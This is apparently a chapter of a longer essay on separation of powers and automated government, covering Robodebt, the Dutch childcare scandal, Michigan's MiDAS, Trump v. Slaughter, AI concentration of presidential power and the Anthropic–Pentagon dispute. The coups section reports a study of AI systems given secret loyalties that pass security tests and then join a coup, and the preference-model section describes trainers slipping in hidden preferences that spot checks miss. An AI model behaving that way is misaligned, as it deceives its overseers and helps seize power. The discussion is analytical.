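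Hobbes thought that whoever commanded the army also had to keep the power to judge. A ruler who believes this is likely to treat the hearing as a formality, which shows how easily the habit of acting in separate stages can be lost. Kavanagh warns that any body checking its own decisions may be too biased to do it properly.

An AI system might have one advantage over a human here. A judge who rules a confession inadmissible cannot then forget it, but a fresh copy of a model could decide the farmer's case without having been given the inspectors' file. However, the system would still control what the copy was given and could ignore its verdict.

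The legal scholar Eoin Carolan argues in *Revitalising the social foundations of the separation of powers?* that separation works only if the institutions are independent of one another and have the authority to hold one another to account. A system that merely divides up its own work meets neither condition. It might give the farmer a hearing this October and cancel hearings next year because the wells have got worse. She would have no right to a hearing, because nobody could order the system to bring them back.

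Separate institutions also make it harder to keep a bad purpose secret. Carolan points out that a body that wants to target a group, but needs help from others, can be sure of success only if it tells them what it intends. A council that passed a pesticide ban to ruin one farm would have to tell the inspectors and the judge its purpose or risk that they wouldn't help, while a single system would not have to tell anyone.

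Even real institutions can go through the stages without giving this protection. Carolan describes how Hungary's government lowered the retirement age for judges, which removed 274 of them, and let a new office with close ties to the executive fill the vacancies. The European Commission won a court case against the change, but on grounds of age discrimination. It later accepted that Hungary had complied, although the government had been able to keep the judges it preferred. After that, a Hungarian farmer could still have had notice, a hearing and a reasoned judgment, but from a judge the government had picked.

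### What the stages cost

While the council debated and the growers used up their supplies, the pesticide kept reaching the wells. Waldron concentrates on the person the government is about to punish and says much less about the people who drink the water. He does allow the government to act before there is a law if there is a very good reason.

Polluted wells may be such a reason, but mainly for stopping the spraying. The city could order every farm to stop immediately, hold a hearing within days, and fine only those who ignored the order. A fine for spraying before the order would not clean the wells, so it can usually wait for the full process.

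Delay also has a political drawback. Huq warns that a government with too many points where someone can block a decision may become paralysed, and that paralysis can make people want a strongman. The laboratory study of gridlock by Forteza and his colleagues gives this worry some support. Huq adds that power can be slowed down without relying on three branches. American agencies, for example, publish draft rules and invite comments before making them final. A process like this would let the growers comment on the ban but would not give the farmer access to a judge.

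Roussin (2017), in *An Obsolete Separation of Powers?*, complains that Waldron revives old principles without working out how to apply them in an age of political parties and administrative agencies. Waldron partly admits this, writing that the principle may be dying but that people should at least know what they are losing. His suggestion that agencies separate their own staff only begins to address the problem.

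Faster procedures would not remove another drawback. Waldron concedes that letting people argue about what a law means makes the law less certain. Suppose a farmer's lawyer persuades the court that the ban does not cover seed treated before September. Growers who threw such seed away have wasted their money, and everyone can rely on the notice less because the ban may have other exceptions. Waldron thinks this tension between argument and certainty is largely unavoidable.

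AI could reduce some of the delay, because much of it comes from drafting rules, reading objections and writing out reasons. It could do little about the fifth stage. Even if a model wrote the ban in a minute, the growers would still need a season to change what they spray.

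## Government by software, from 2002

Governments used computers to skip some of Waldron's ten stages long before AI could draft a law. Since 1990, Dutch drivers caught speeding by a camera have received fines that no official has considered. Before then, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a driver who still refused to pay went before a judge. Under the new system, the camera's data went to a central collection agency, whose computers sent out a fixed fine. Drivers could appeal to a prosecutor, but few did. The new law also removed the chance of a smaller fine for drivers who proved that a traffic sign was missing.

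*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) uses these fines as one of two examples of how automation changes who makes the law.

### From caseworkers to designers

Their other example is Dutch student grants. Officials used to decide each application largely as they saw fit. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Officials also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law set out the assessment in such detail that staff only had to type in the forms.

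This got rid of a lot of prejudice, since officials could no longer judge people by, for example, whether they came by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research that found officials' decisions were legally sounder when software fully supported them.

A program cannot apply a vague word in a statute until somebody has decided exactly what it means. Caseworkers used to decide this case by case, and often disagreed, but now the software's designers decide it once for everybody. Bovens and Zouridis call this "a form of legislation", although no parliament votes on it. The same program then applies the rule to each person, so writing the rule and applying it become almost one act. Courts can still step in, and one rejected the designers' reading of the rules on students' travel expenses.

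Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliament or the national audit office to review such software, and agencies to publish its decision trees. They also wanted hardship clauses, which let an official depart from the rules when the result would be plainly unjust. They limited their argument to large agencies that decide thousands of similar cases, which excludes work such as teaching and nursing. The argument works best where the law already has an "if this, then that" form.

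### Rules that changed in translation

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron described what happens when programmers get the law wrong. American agencies must normally invite public comment when they make a general rule, and give reasons and a hearing when they decide one person's case. Software does both at once, and Citron argued that it usually does so without either protection.

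Her main example is the system that Colorado introduced in September 2004 to decide claims for public benefits. By April 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that were not in any law. Another violated state law by cutting off food stamps for people with past drug problems. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Colorado had tested it in a few counties for only twenty days before using it statewide.

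Even a hearing might not have exposed these rules. Citron imagines a woman of sixty who loses her flat, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can entitle her to more food stamps, but the program classifies her as not homeless. A caseworker may have entered the wrong facts, or the program may wrongly exclude anyone who has stayed with relatives. The program also included a question about whether the claimant was a "beggar", which no law required. Because the program kept no record of its steps, the woman cannot tell whether to dispute the facts or the rule. The official hearing her case may also trust the computer too readily, which is known as automation bias.

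American courts decide how thorough a hearing must be by weighing its cost against what it is likely to achieve, and Citron thinks this test gives the wrong answer for software. Suppose an expert charges $20,000 to examine the code, and the woman's claim is worth $1,000. A court that looks only at her case will refuse to pay for the expert. But if the same faulty rule has cost 5,000 people $1,000 each, one examination could correct $5 million in losses.

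Automated errors are both worse and easier to repair than a caseworker's. A faulty rule in a program harms everyone it covers, whereas a careless caseworker harms only her own clients. A single correction to the rule helps everyone affected, but someone has to make it. A Denver newspaper reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, and Colorado did not correct the rule until March 2007.

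### Robodebt

Colorado's wrong rules seem to have been accidents. In Australia, government lawyers warned before a new welfare program began that its central rule might be unlawful.

From 2015 the Department of Human Services used software to look for benefit overpayments dating back to 2010. The law based benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures from employers covered the whole year. The program divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

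In an example with invented numbers, a shop worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and lives on benefits until June. Her income for the year is A$13,000. The program spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits without reporting it. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid by A$200 in each of those 13 fortnights. The program gives her a debt of A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

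Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady pay. Officials had used it before, but rarely, and usually with the person's agreement and other evidence. Under the new scheme, which Australians came to call Robodebt, the department asked people to explain the difference between the two sets of figures. If they could not find payslips or bank statements, sometimes for a job they had left years earlier, it relied on the average. The department had legal powers to get pay records itself, but it left people to prove they did not owe the money.

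A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, examined the scheme in 2022 and 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* describes early warnings. In 2014 the department's own analysis found that over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff had worked out by hand. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that such debts might not be consistent with it, and that department thought parliament would have to change the law.

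The proposal ministers considered in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The commission concluded that one senior official had set out to mislead the cabinet. Under Robodebt, a department therefore replaced parliament's fortnightly rule with an annual one without a vote in parliament.

A tribunal caught the error within two years. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate using fortnightly pay records. The department did not appeal, and it kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so people with the same problem could not learn of the ruling. The Canberra Times pointed out that an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made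 the issue public. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that the official in charge of the department's internal reviews had never read Carney's decision.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also looked into the scheme in 2017 but did not examine whether it was legal. In 2019 he drafted a section on legality for a second report. He removed it after the head of the department told him the legal position was "not uncertain".

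Two women eventually forced the government to act by suing in the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt within days. Deanna Amato sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging alone could not support a debt, and on 19 November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. By then the scheme had run for about four and a half years, including 32 months after Carney's ruling. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a later Federal Court judgment in which the judge said the government could have avoided the hardship by either following the tribunal's decision or appealing it.

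By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them. Robodebt cost A$971 million and saved about A$406 million, although the government had budgeted for savings of A$4.8 billion.

A class action ended in 2020 with a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent law on automated decisions, a body to audit them, and publication of the rules inside the software. It also recommended that the tribunal publish its important rulings on social security. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations fully or in principle, and a new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024.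 But Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, was still calling for the law on automated decisions in March 2026, after the national anti-corruption commission had finished its inquiry into Robodebt.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

An Australian tribunal ruled against the department early on, but the highest administrative court in the Netherlands sided with the tax authority against parents accused of claiming too much childcare benefit.

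The authority paid the benefit in advance, and parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the authority held that she was entitled to nothing. A parent who had received €10,000 and was €300 short on her share could have to repay the whole €10,000. The statute did not clearly require this all-or-nothing reading.

From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past cases to give applications a risk score, and staff checked the ones that scored highest. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 to be unlawful and discriminatory. Officials also acted against whole groups without looking at each family. In 2014 they stopped payments to more than 200 families because they suspected the childminding agency those families used.

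All three branches were involved. Parliament had passed the law without a hardship clause and wanted tougher action against fraud. The ministry defended the all-or-nothing reading, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld it from about 2011. Parents could get a hearing, but it did them little good, because once a judge had accepted that reading, the only question left was whether they had all the receipts. It hardly mattered how small or innocent the mistake was.

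The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading on 23 October 2019, after about eight years. By that time the national ombudsman had criticized the treatment of the 2014 families, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL had uncovered much of the story. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, had kept pressing ministers for answers. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the executive, parliament and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned the next month.

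In October 2021 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, agreed that the failings were serious and involved every branch. But it judged that the Dutch system had worked in the end, since Dutch journalists, politicians and judges had stopped the practice. That is true, but it took them eight years, while families were repaying money they did not owe.

The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged, and by 2025 it had recognized more than 40,000 of them. Parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law in 2020, and in 2022 the government opened a public register of the algorithms it uses. Bovens and Zouridis had proposed hardship clauses and more openness about the software two decades earlier.

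### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency automated accusations, verdicts and penalties with a system called MiDAS, which began operating in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with those of employers. Like Robodebt, it sometimes averaged a person's earnings over a longer period, in this case a quarter, and so attributed income to weeks when the person had not worked.

When the figures did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a short questionnaire asking, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information. It often sent the form to an online account that people had stopped checking once they found work. If she did not answer within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud. She then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount, and the state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

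A claimant could appeal, so nearly all the later stages in Waldron's list were available in theory, but many people first heard of the accusation after the deadline had passed. The system treated a failure to respond as an admission of guilt, and nobody had to look at the evidence before the penalty.

Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015. That autumn, the agency stopped letting MiDAS make fraud findings by itself, which it had done for almost two years. Agency staff reviewed about 22,000 findings that the system had made without human involvement and reversed 93 per cent of them. They also reviewed cases in which an employee had played some part, and reversed close to half. Human involvement had helped, but much less than one would hope, which supports Citron's warning about automation bias.

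State law now forbids the agency to find fraud based only on a discrepancy detected by a computer. An employee must examine the facts and reach an independent conclusion. The agency refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million.

### If the reviewers had used the same system

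None of this software resembled the AI of 2026. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer as saying that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. Its central step was a division that anyone could do by hand. The Dutch risk model did learn from data, but people chose the all-or-nothing reading of the law that ruined families.

People also chose these systems, and some defended them after they had good reason to know better. An Australian department without computers could still have averaged incomes unlawfully, but it could hardly have done so for several hundred thousand people. Public inquiries tend to study disasters, so they reveal little about how often automated government goes wrong. Millions of people receive correct automated tax bills and student grants.

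How these failures were corrected may be more relevant to a single AI system than the failures themselves. In Australia and Michigan, the people who found the mistake did not rely on the program that had made it. Carney started from the Social Security Act and asked what proof it required. If his tribunal had checked each debt with the department's software, it would have got the department's figure every time and seemed to confirm the debt. Similarly, running Michigan's 22,000 cases through MiDAS again would have produced about 22,000 findings of fraud.

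The Dutch affair complicates this, because judges who did not use the tax authority's software still shared its mistake for eight years. But people outside the courts had not committed themselves to the all-or-nothing reading and could keep asking whether it was fair. If the ombudsman, members of parliament and journalists had all relied on one model whose answers supported that reading, parents would have found it harder to get anyone to take up their case.

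A modern AI model might well have done better than these programs. It can read a statute, and the conflict between a fortnightly rule and an annual average is not hard to spot. A tribunal with such a model might have found the flaw in Robodebt in the scheme's first week. But if the department had used the same model, both might have made the same mistake.

In Australia, too, finding the flaw was easier than stopping the scheme. Officials had legal advice about the flaw in 2014, and Carney explained it clearly in 2017. The scheme continued until people outside the department challenged it in a court whose ruling the government could not limit to a single case.

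## How AI could give one leader control of the whole executive

Australian officials kept Robodebt going for years after government lawyers had questioned it. Elsewhere, officials have stopped an abuse of power before any court or parliament heard of it. In September 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of several hundred people who had worked for or donated to President Nixon's election opponent, and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, and they agreed to do nothing. Walters locked the list in a safe and handed it to Congress the following year.

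### Officials as a check

During the Watergate scandal, which ended Nixon's presidency, officials also leaked, resigned and refused orders. Mark Felt, the second-highest official at the FBI, passed details of the investigation to a newspaper reporter. In October 1973 the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating Nixon, and his deputy also refused to do it. The next official in line, Robert Bork, fired the prosecutor. But the refusals showed the public that something was badly wrong, and Nixon soon had to accept a new prosecutor.

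Most resistance is more ordinary than this. Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer for the government, describes civil servants who carry out an order slowly, interpret it in their own way, or don't know what the president wants. He quotes Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the White House giving orders "and nothing will happen". Rozenshtein thinks this kind of resistance has limited presidents more than the law has.

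Resistance by officials is not a very dependable check. An unelected official who can stall an illegal order can also stall a lawful one that voters chose. Many officials do not resist at all. When Hitler wanted a man named Luftgas killed for hoarding eggs, the justice ministry handed him over within four days. Madison wanted each branch to have a will of its own but did not say the same of each official, so his design does not protect this kind of resistance.

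### From Myers to Slaughter

Under the unitary executive theory, officials who resist the president are using power that belongs to him. *A President Unbound*, a critical article in the *California Law Review*, traces the modern theory to young lawyers in the Reagan administration, including John Roberts and Samuel Alito, now Supreme Court justices. The theory's supporters claim a much older origin. In 1789 Madison told the first Congress that the lowest officials should depend on the president, and the president on the community.

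The courts have mostly argued about dismissal, because a president who can fire an official has a good chance of controlling him.

| Case | Office | Could Congress limit the president's power to fire the holder? |
|---|---|---|
| *Myers v. United States* (1926) | Postmaster in Portland, Oregon | No |
| *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) | Member of the Federal Trade Commission | Yes |
| *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) | Independent counsel, who investigated senior officials | Yes |
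| *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) | Single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | No |
| *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) | Member of the Federal Trade Commission | No |

The Supreme Court has changed its position on whether Congress can limit the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud. Five commissioners run the agency, serving seven-year terms, and Congress had allowed the president to remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court upheld that limit in 1935 because it considered the agency's work mostly like that of a court or a legislature. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, telling them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

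On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that the FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies, holds its own hearings and sues in federal court under about 80 statutes, and he regarded all this as executive work. His main argument was that officials answer to the president because he can fire them, and the president answers to the voters. Roberts quoted Hamilton's warning that having several people in charge of the executive tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Bagehot defended the British cabinet in much the same way.

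The argument has a gap, because voters get one vote every four years on everything a president does and can hardly use it to object to one FTC case. A president in his second term will not face them again, and in the economists' model, a ruler in his last term takes everything. Roberts replies to those who prefer independent agencies that these agencies often end up answering to Congress instead. That is probably true, but an agency that has to satisfy both the president and Congress is harder for either to misuse.

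According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the ruling will probably apply to most other commissions that can sue, write binding rules and judge claims. The Court left open whether the ruling covers the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. In a separate ruling, the Court held that Trump had fired Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, without first giving her a chance to argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center.

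For more than a century, agencies that combine legislative, executive and judicial functions have been acceptable partly because each covered a narrow subject. *Slaughter* makes many of them answer to one person, the president. Courts can still review what the agencies do, but a president who wanted to punish a company could now expect help from several of them at once. He would still have to know what each agency was doing, because the power to dismiss officials gives him little control over decisions he doesn't know about.

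### Five sources of presidential power

In a lecture at the University of Toledo eight months before *Slaughter*, Rozenshtein described five ways AI could concentrate power in the White House. Emergency powers, perfect enforcement, control of information and secret national security systems would all expand what a president can do. A model of the president's preferences would increase his control over how officials use that power.

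Courts usually defer to presidents in an emergency, and Rozenshtein thinks the main limit on emergency powers has been that emergencies end. AI could remove this limit by making attacks on power grids and banks so cheap that the threat never goes away. Surveillance set up for one crisis would still be running when the next began, and the president's own AI might decide what counted as a crisis. But Rozenshtein also mentions that more than 40 national emergencies are already in force, which suggests that the limit had mostly failed even without AI.

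He points out that the US Constitution restricts the government's power to silence people but not its power to speak. A White House could use AI to send every citizen a different message. In his example, a scandal breaks in 2027, and a worried parent reads that the investigation will take money from the police while the law student next door reads that it violates due process. This would work best if opponents lacked similar tools, but they would probably have them in a country with several AI companies.

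Rozenshtein's national security argument uses the law professor Ashley Deeks's idea of a "double black box", in which nobody can fully explain why an AI system made a decision and secrecy laws prevent most people from asking. He imagines a military AI that detects a foreign probe of the power grid at 3:47 a.m. and disables part of the attacker's air defences within three minutes. Neither Congress nor the president takes part in the decision. Congress finds out from television, and the president hears about it over breakfast. The example shows power moving from Congress to a machine and whoever wrote its standing orders, but not clearly to the president.

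### Enforcing every law

Governments have never had enough police and inspectors to enforce every rule, so officials have to choose which ones to enforce. Sunstein counts this discretion as a safeguard. Rozenshtein worries that AI could make the choice unnecessary.

In his immigration example, a president tells the Department of Homeland Security to build one system that combines face recognition, cameras, financial records and social media. The system finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and writes an enforcement order for each person. Officers then carry out millions of orders without deciding which cases matter.

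Existing law may not prevent a president from using AI to control the whole executive. Under the Constitution, the president must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and a president could argue that this permits total enforcement, or even requires it now that it is possible. A system that treats identical violations identically might satisfy equal protection better than human officers do, and if it also makes fewer mistakes, it might satisfy due process.

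Legislators set penalties on the assumption that most offenders won't be caught. Suppose police catch one speeding trip in 50 and the fine is $500. Someone who speeds on 100 trips a year then pays an average of $1,000 in fines. If cameras catch every trip, the same driver pays $50,000, which is 50 times as much, although no legislature has voted to change the law.

Most drivers would slow down long before they owed $50,000, and a supporter of the speed limit may see nothing wrong with that. Strict enforcement can also help get rid of bad laws. President Ulysses Grant said in 1869 that he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly. This is close to Locke's reasoning, since legislators who have to pay the fines themselves will want them to be sensible. But repealing a law or reducing a penalty takes a new law, which a president who likes the old one can veto.

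A leader who wanted to stay in power would probably prefer perfect detection to perfect enforcement. If the government has a record of everyone's small offences, it can ignore its supporters' offences and prosecute a journalist's. A judge who looked only at the journalist's case would see a real offence and solid evidence. Rozenshtein concentrates on uniform enforcement, which is less dangerous in this respect because it would anger the president's supporters too. Officials can already prosecute selectively, but they have to find an offence first, and someone has to be willing to look for it.

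### A model of the president's preferences

Rozenshtein's fifth mechanism is a model that would learn a president's views and check other people's work against them. He estimates that even a hard-working president can follow only 20 or 30 big issues and leaves the rest to officials. With such a model, the president would in effect have an opinion on wetland permits, organic food labels and rural broadband. To keep the model accurate, staff would occasionally show the president a few of its decisions and ask if he agreed.

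That last step would give the president much less control than it seems to. Suppose the model makes a million decisions a year, and the president would have decided 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, differently. If he reviews 100 decisions chosen at random, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) that he will find none he disagrees with. Whoever trains the model could add preferences of their own and the president might not notice, and an official told that "the president wants this" could not tell whether he did.

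The system would also weaken the argument in *Slaughter*. Roberts argues that everyone knows whom to blame because one person is in charge. But if a model refuses a farmer's wetland permit, the president can say he never heard of the farmer, and the official can say she was following the president. Rozenshtein suggests that the model would still be acceptable under the Court's reasoning, since it would bring millions of decisions into line with the only official the whole country elects. He offers this as a reason to doubt the theory.

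Some laws would still limit this kind of control. Statutes often specify which facts an agency must consider, and a court can cancel a decision that ignores them. An agency that refused the permit because a model predicted the president's displeasure would have trouble defending its decision, at least if the farmer could find out the reason and afford to sue.

The only real case Rozenshtein gives is from early 2025, when the Trump administration sent federal employees an email titled "Fork in the Road" that offered them a way to resign. By his account, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office created to cut costs, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies. It later asked employees what they had achieved each week and used AI to assess whether their work was critical to the agency's mission. Rozenshtein argues that the same tools could measure loyalty or dissent in every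 email and memo. He infers this from what he says DOGE did, but sorting replies to a resignation offer is a much simpler task. He makes the stronger point that Meta could not have refused to supply the model, because anyone can download and run Llama.

The *Slaughter* ruling and AI are more worrying together than either is alone. Before the ruling, an FTC commissioner could have ignored the president's AI model without much risk. If she ignored it now, the model would report it and the president could replace her the same day.

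### Coups that need fewer people

Rozenshtein discusses presidents who stay more or less within the law. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss leaders who do not. They argue that anyone who seized power in the past needed many people to cooperate, and that this protected even countries with weak laws. In the Soviet coup of August 1991, for example, the heads of the army and the KGB were among the plotters, but members of the KGB's Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days.

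The report identifies three risk factors:

- **Open loyalty.** Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally, and would then need no human supporters.
- **Secret loyalty.** People who build AI systems could give them a hidden loyalty. A military robot might pass every security test and still take part in a coup after the army had deployed it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else at hacking, persuasion, strategy or designing weapons.

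The more people a coup depends on, the more likely it is that someone will refuse to take part. Suppose it needs 20 commanders, and each has a one-in-ten chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. If the commanders are instead 20 copies of one AI model, with the same one-in-ten chance of refusing, and all the copies respond in the same way, the chance that they all obey is 90 per cent. Real commanders watch what the others do, so their decisions are not independent, and one refusal may not be enough to stop a coup, but a plotter would still much prefer to rely on the copies.

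The same correlation could help prevent a coup. If the model reliably refuses unlawful orders, all 20 copies refuse, and the plotter can't turn to a more willing officer. Replacing people with AI therefore makes the outcome depend heavily on how a few people train one model. The Forethought report deals mainly with AI more capable than humans and with armies that have already handed over much of their work to it. Nobody has yet attempted such a coup, so the report argues from incentives. It recommends safeguards, including rules and audits for the companies and several suppliers for critical systems.

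### States that need their citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states treat citizens fairly well partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. That need gives citizens leverage, since they can go on strike, leave the country or refuse to fight. As AI takes over more of this work, governments could lose much of their reason to listen. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if elections continue and no leader wants to be a tyrant.

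Oil-funded states are a rough comparison. A government that gets most of its money from oil needs less from taxpayers, and such governments are often undemocratic. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Strong institutions can evidently survive after a government stops needing its people's labour, although Norway still needed Norwegians to staff them.

Elections also depend on people's cooperation, because people have to count the votes and stop obeying a ruler who loses. If machines counted the votes for the ruler and carried out the ruler's orders, an election could still take place but have little effect.

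### Agencies that are easier to inspect

AI may also make it easier for outsiders to control the executive. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo argues that American agencies have long had to become more expert as problems become more technical, which leaves judges and members of Congress unable to follow what they do. The law has responded by demanding more procedure, which slows agencies down without making their reasoning any clearer. Caputo reads the Supreme Court's recent rulings against agencies as an attempt to shrink government until generalists can understand it again.

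Caputo thinks AI could let a government stay expert and still be understandable. A congressional aide could ask a model to explain a 900-page rule on air pollution, find the assumption that most affects the result and show what happens if it changes. He would have agencies keep a file on each model they use, covering its purpose, tests and versions. A significant change to a model would require a new public process, and courts would defer more to agencies whose systems outsiders could audit.

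This is useful because a claimant's lawyer with a file like Caputo's might have found a false rule in Colorado's benefits program in an afternoon.

But a tool that explains an agency to Congress will also explain it to the White House, which can act much faster on what it learns. Civil servants are protected from political control in large part because nobody above them has time to read their work. A presidential model could also have a perfect file and pass every audit, since its stated purpose would be to do what the president wants. In Bovens's terms, Caputo's proposals improve the explanation and the questioning, but they add consequences only where a court or Congress is willing to impose them.

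### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If AI replaces officials who might refuse an order, the company that supplies the AI could perhaps refuse instead. Anthropic tried this with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for work such as offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, because it could not see what the department typed into Claude, or change or shut down a model it had already delivered.

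In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI made possible surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a danger to the department's supply chain or, on the opposite premise that it was essential to national security, use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without limits.

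Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump used a post on his social media site to order every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

Agencies obeyed the president's post quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything as soon as possible. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. The Securities and Exchange Commission also removed it, although Congress had designed both agencies to be partly independent of the president. This does not fit well with Rozenshtein's description of an ungovernable bureaucracy. A president can already get quick obedience when an order is simple, public and easy to check. AI would matter more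 for the thousands of obscure decisions that are complicated, out of public view and hard to check.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and by then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models. Lin also noted that a day after the formal designation, a senior official had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". She accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but not that it could use that freedom to ruin a critic.

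On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, for reasons set out in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The law behind this designation covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic might have no off switch, but it trains every new version, and the department can't use an old one forever. The judges also found that the government had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

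Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about deception and sabotage and did not apply to a company that openly states its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being officially labeled a threat to national security.

The two courts disagree less about the facts than the results suggest. Anthropic could not interfere with the version of Claude the department already had, but it could influence the next one. The department tests each new model before using it, which reduces the risk, though Forethought worries that tests may miss secret loyalties. Governments have good reason to fear a supplier that can change how their officials' main tool behaves.

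### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

Anthropic's refusal did little directly to check the executive. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the other model-makers had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, so the department could buy elsewhere. In Madison's terms, Anthropic had a means of resisting and a motive, but the executive could threaten its income. The refusal did make the dispute public, much as Richardson's resignation had. Without it, few people would have learned that the department insisted on keeping these two uses open, or been able to ask Congress to forbid them.

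Whether a company should have this power is a separate matter. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on. No voter chose Amodei, and another company's owner might use the same power to protect profits or a foreign customer. Hegseth's complaint about a veto also had some basis. A department official said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits.

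A company that could approve or block government operations as they happened would hold executive power without answering to anyone. Refusing to sell for a stated purpose seems easier to defend because, as with a resignation, the company gives up the work and the government remains free to find someone else. Anthropic's two restrictions were closer to a refusal to sell, since the company had announced them in advance and could not enforce them, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

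Limiting AI to "lawful" uses also restricts the executive less than it appears to. Much of the law on surveillance dates from a time when nobody could read everyone's records at once, so a use may be lawful only because Congress never considered it. Congress is the right body to decide whether such uses should be allowed. Until it does, the executive decides for itself what the law allows, often in secret, and a supplier may be one of the few outsiders who know enough to object.

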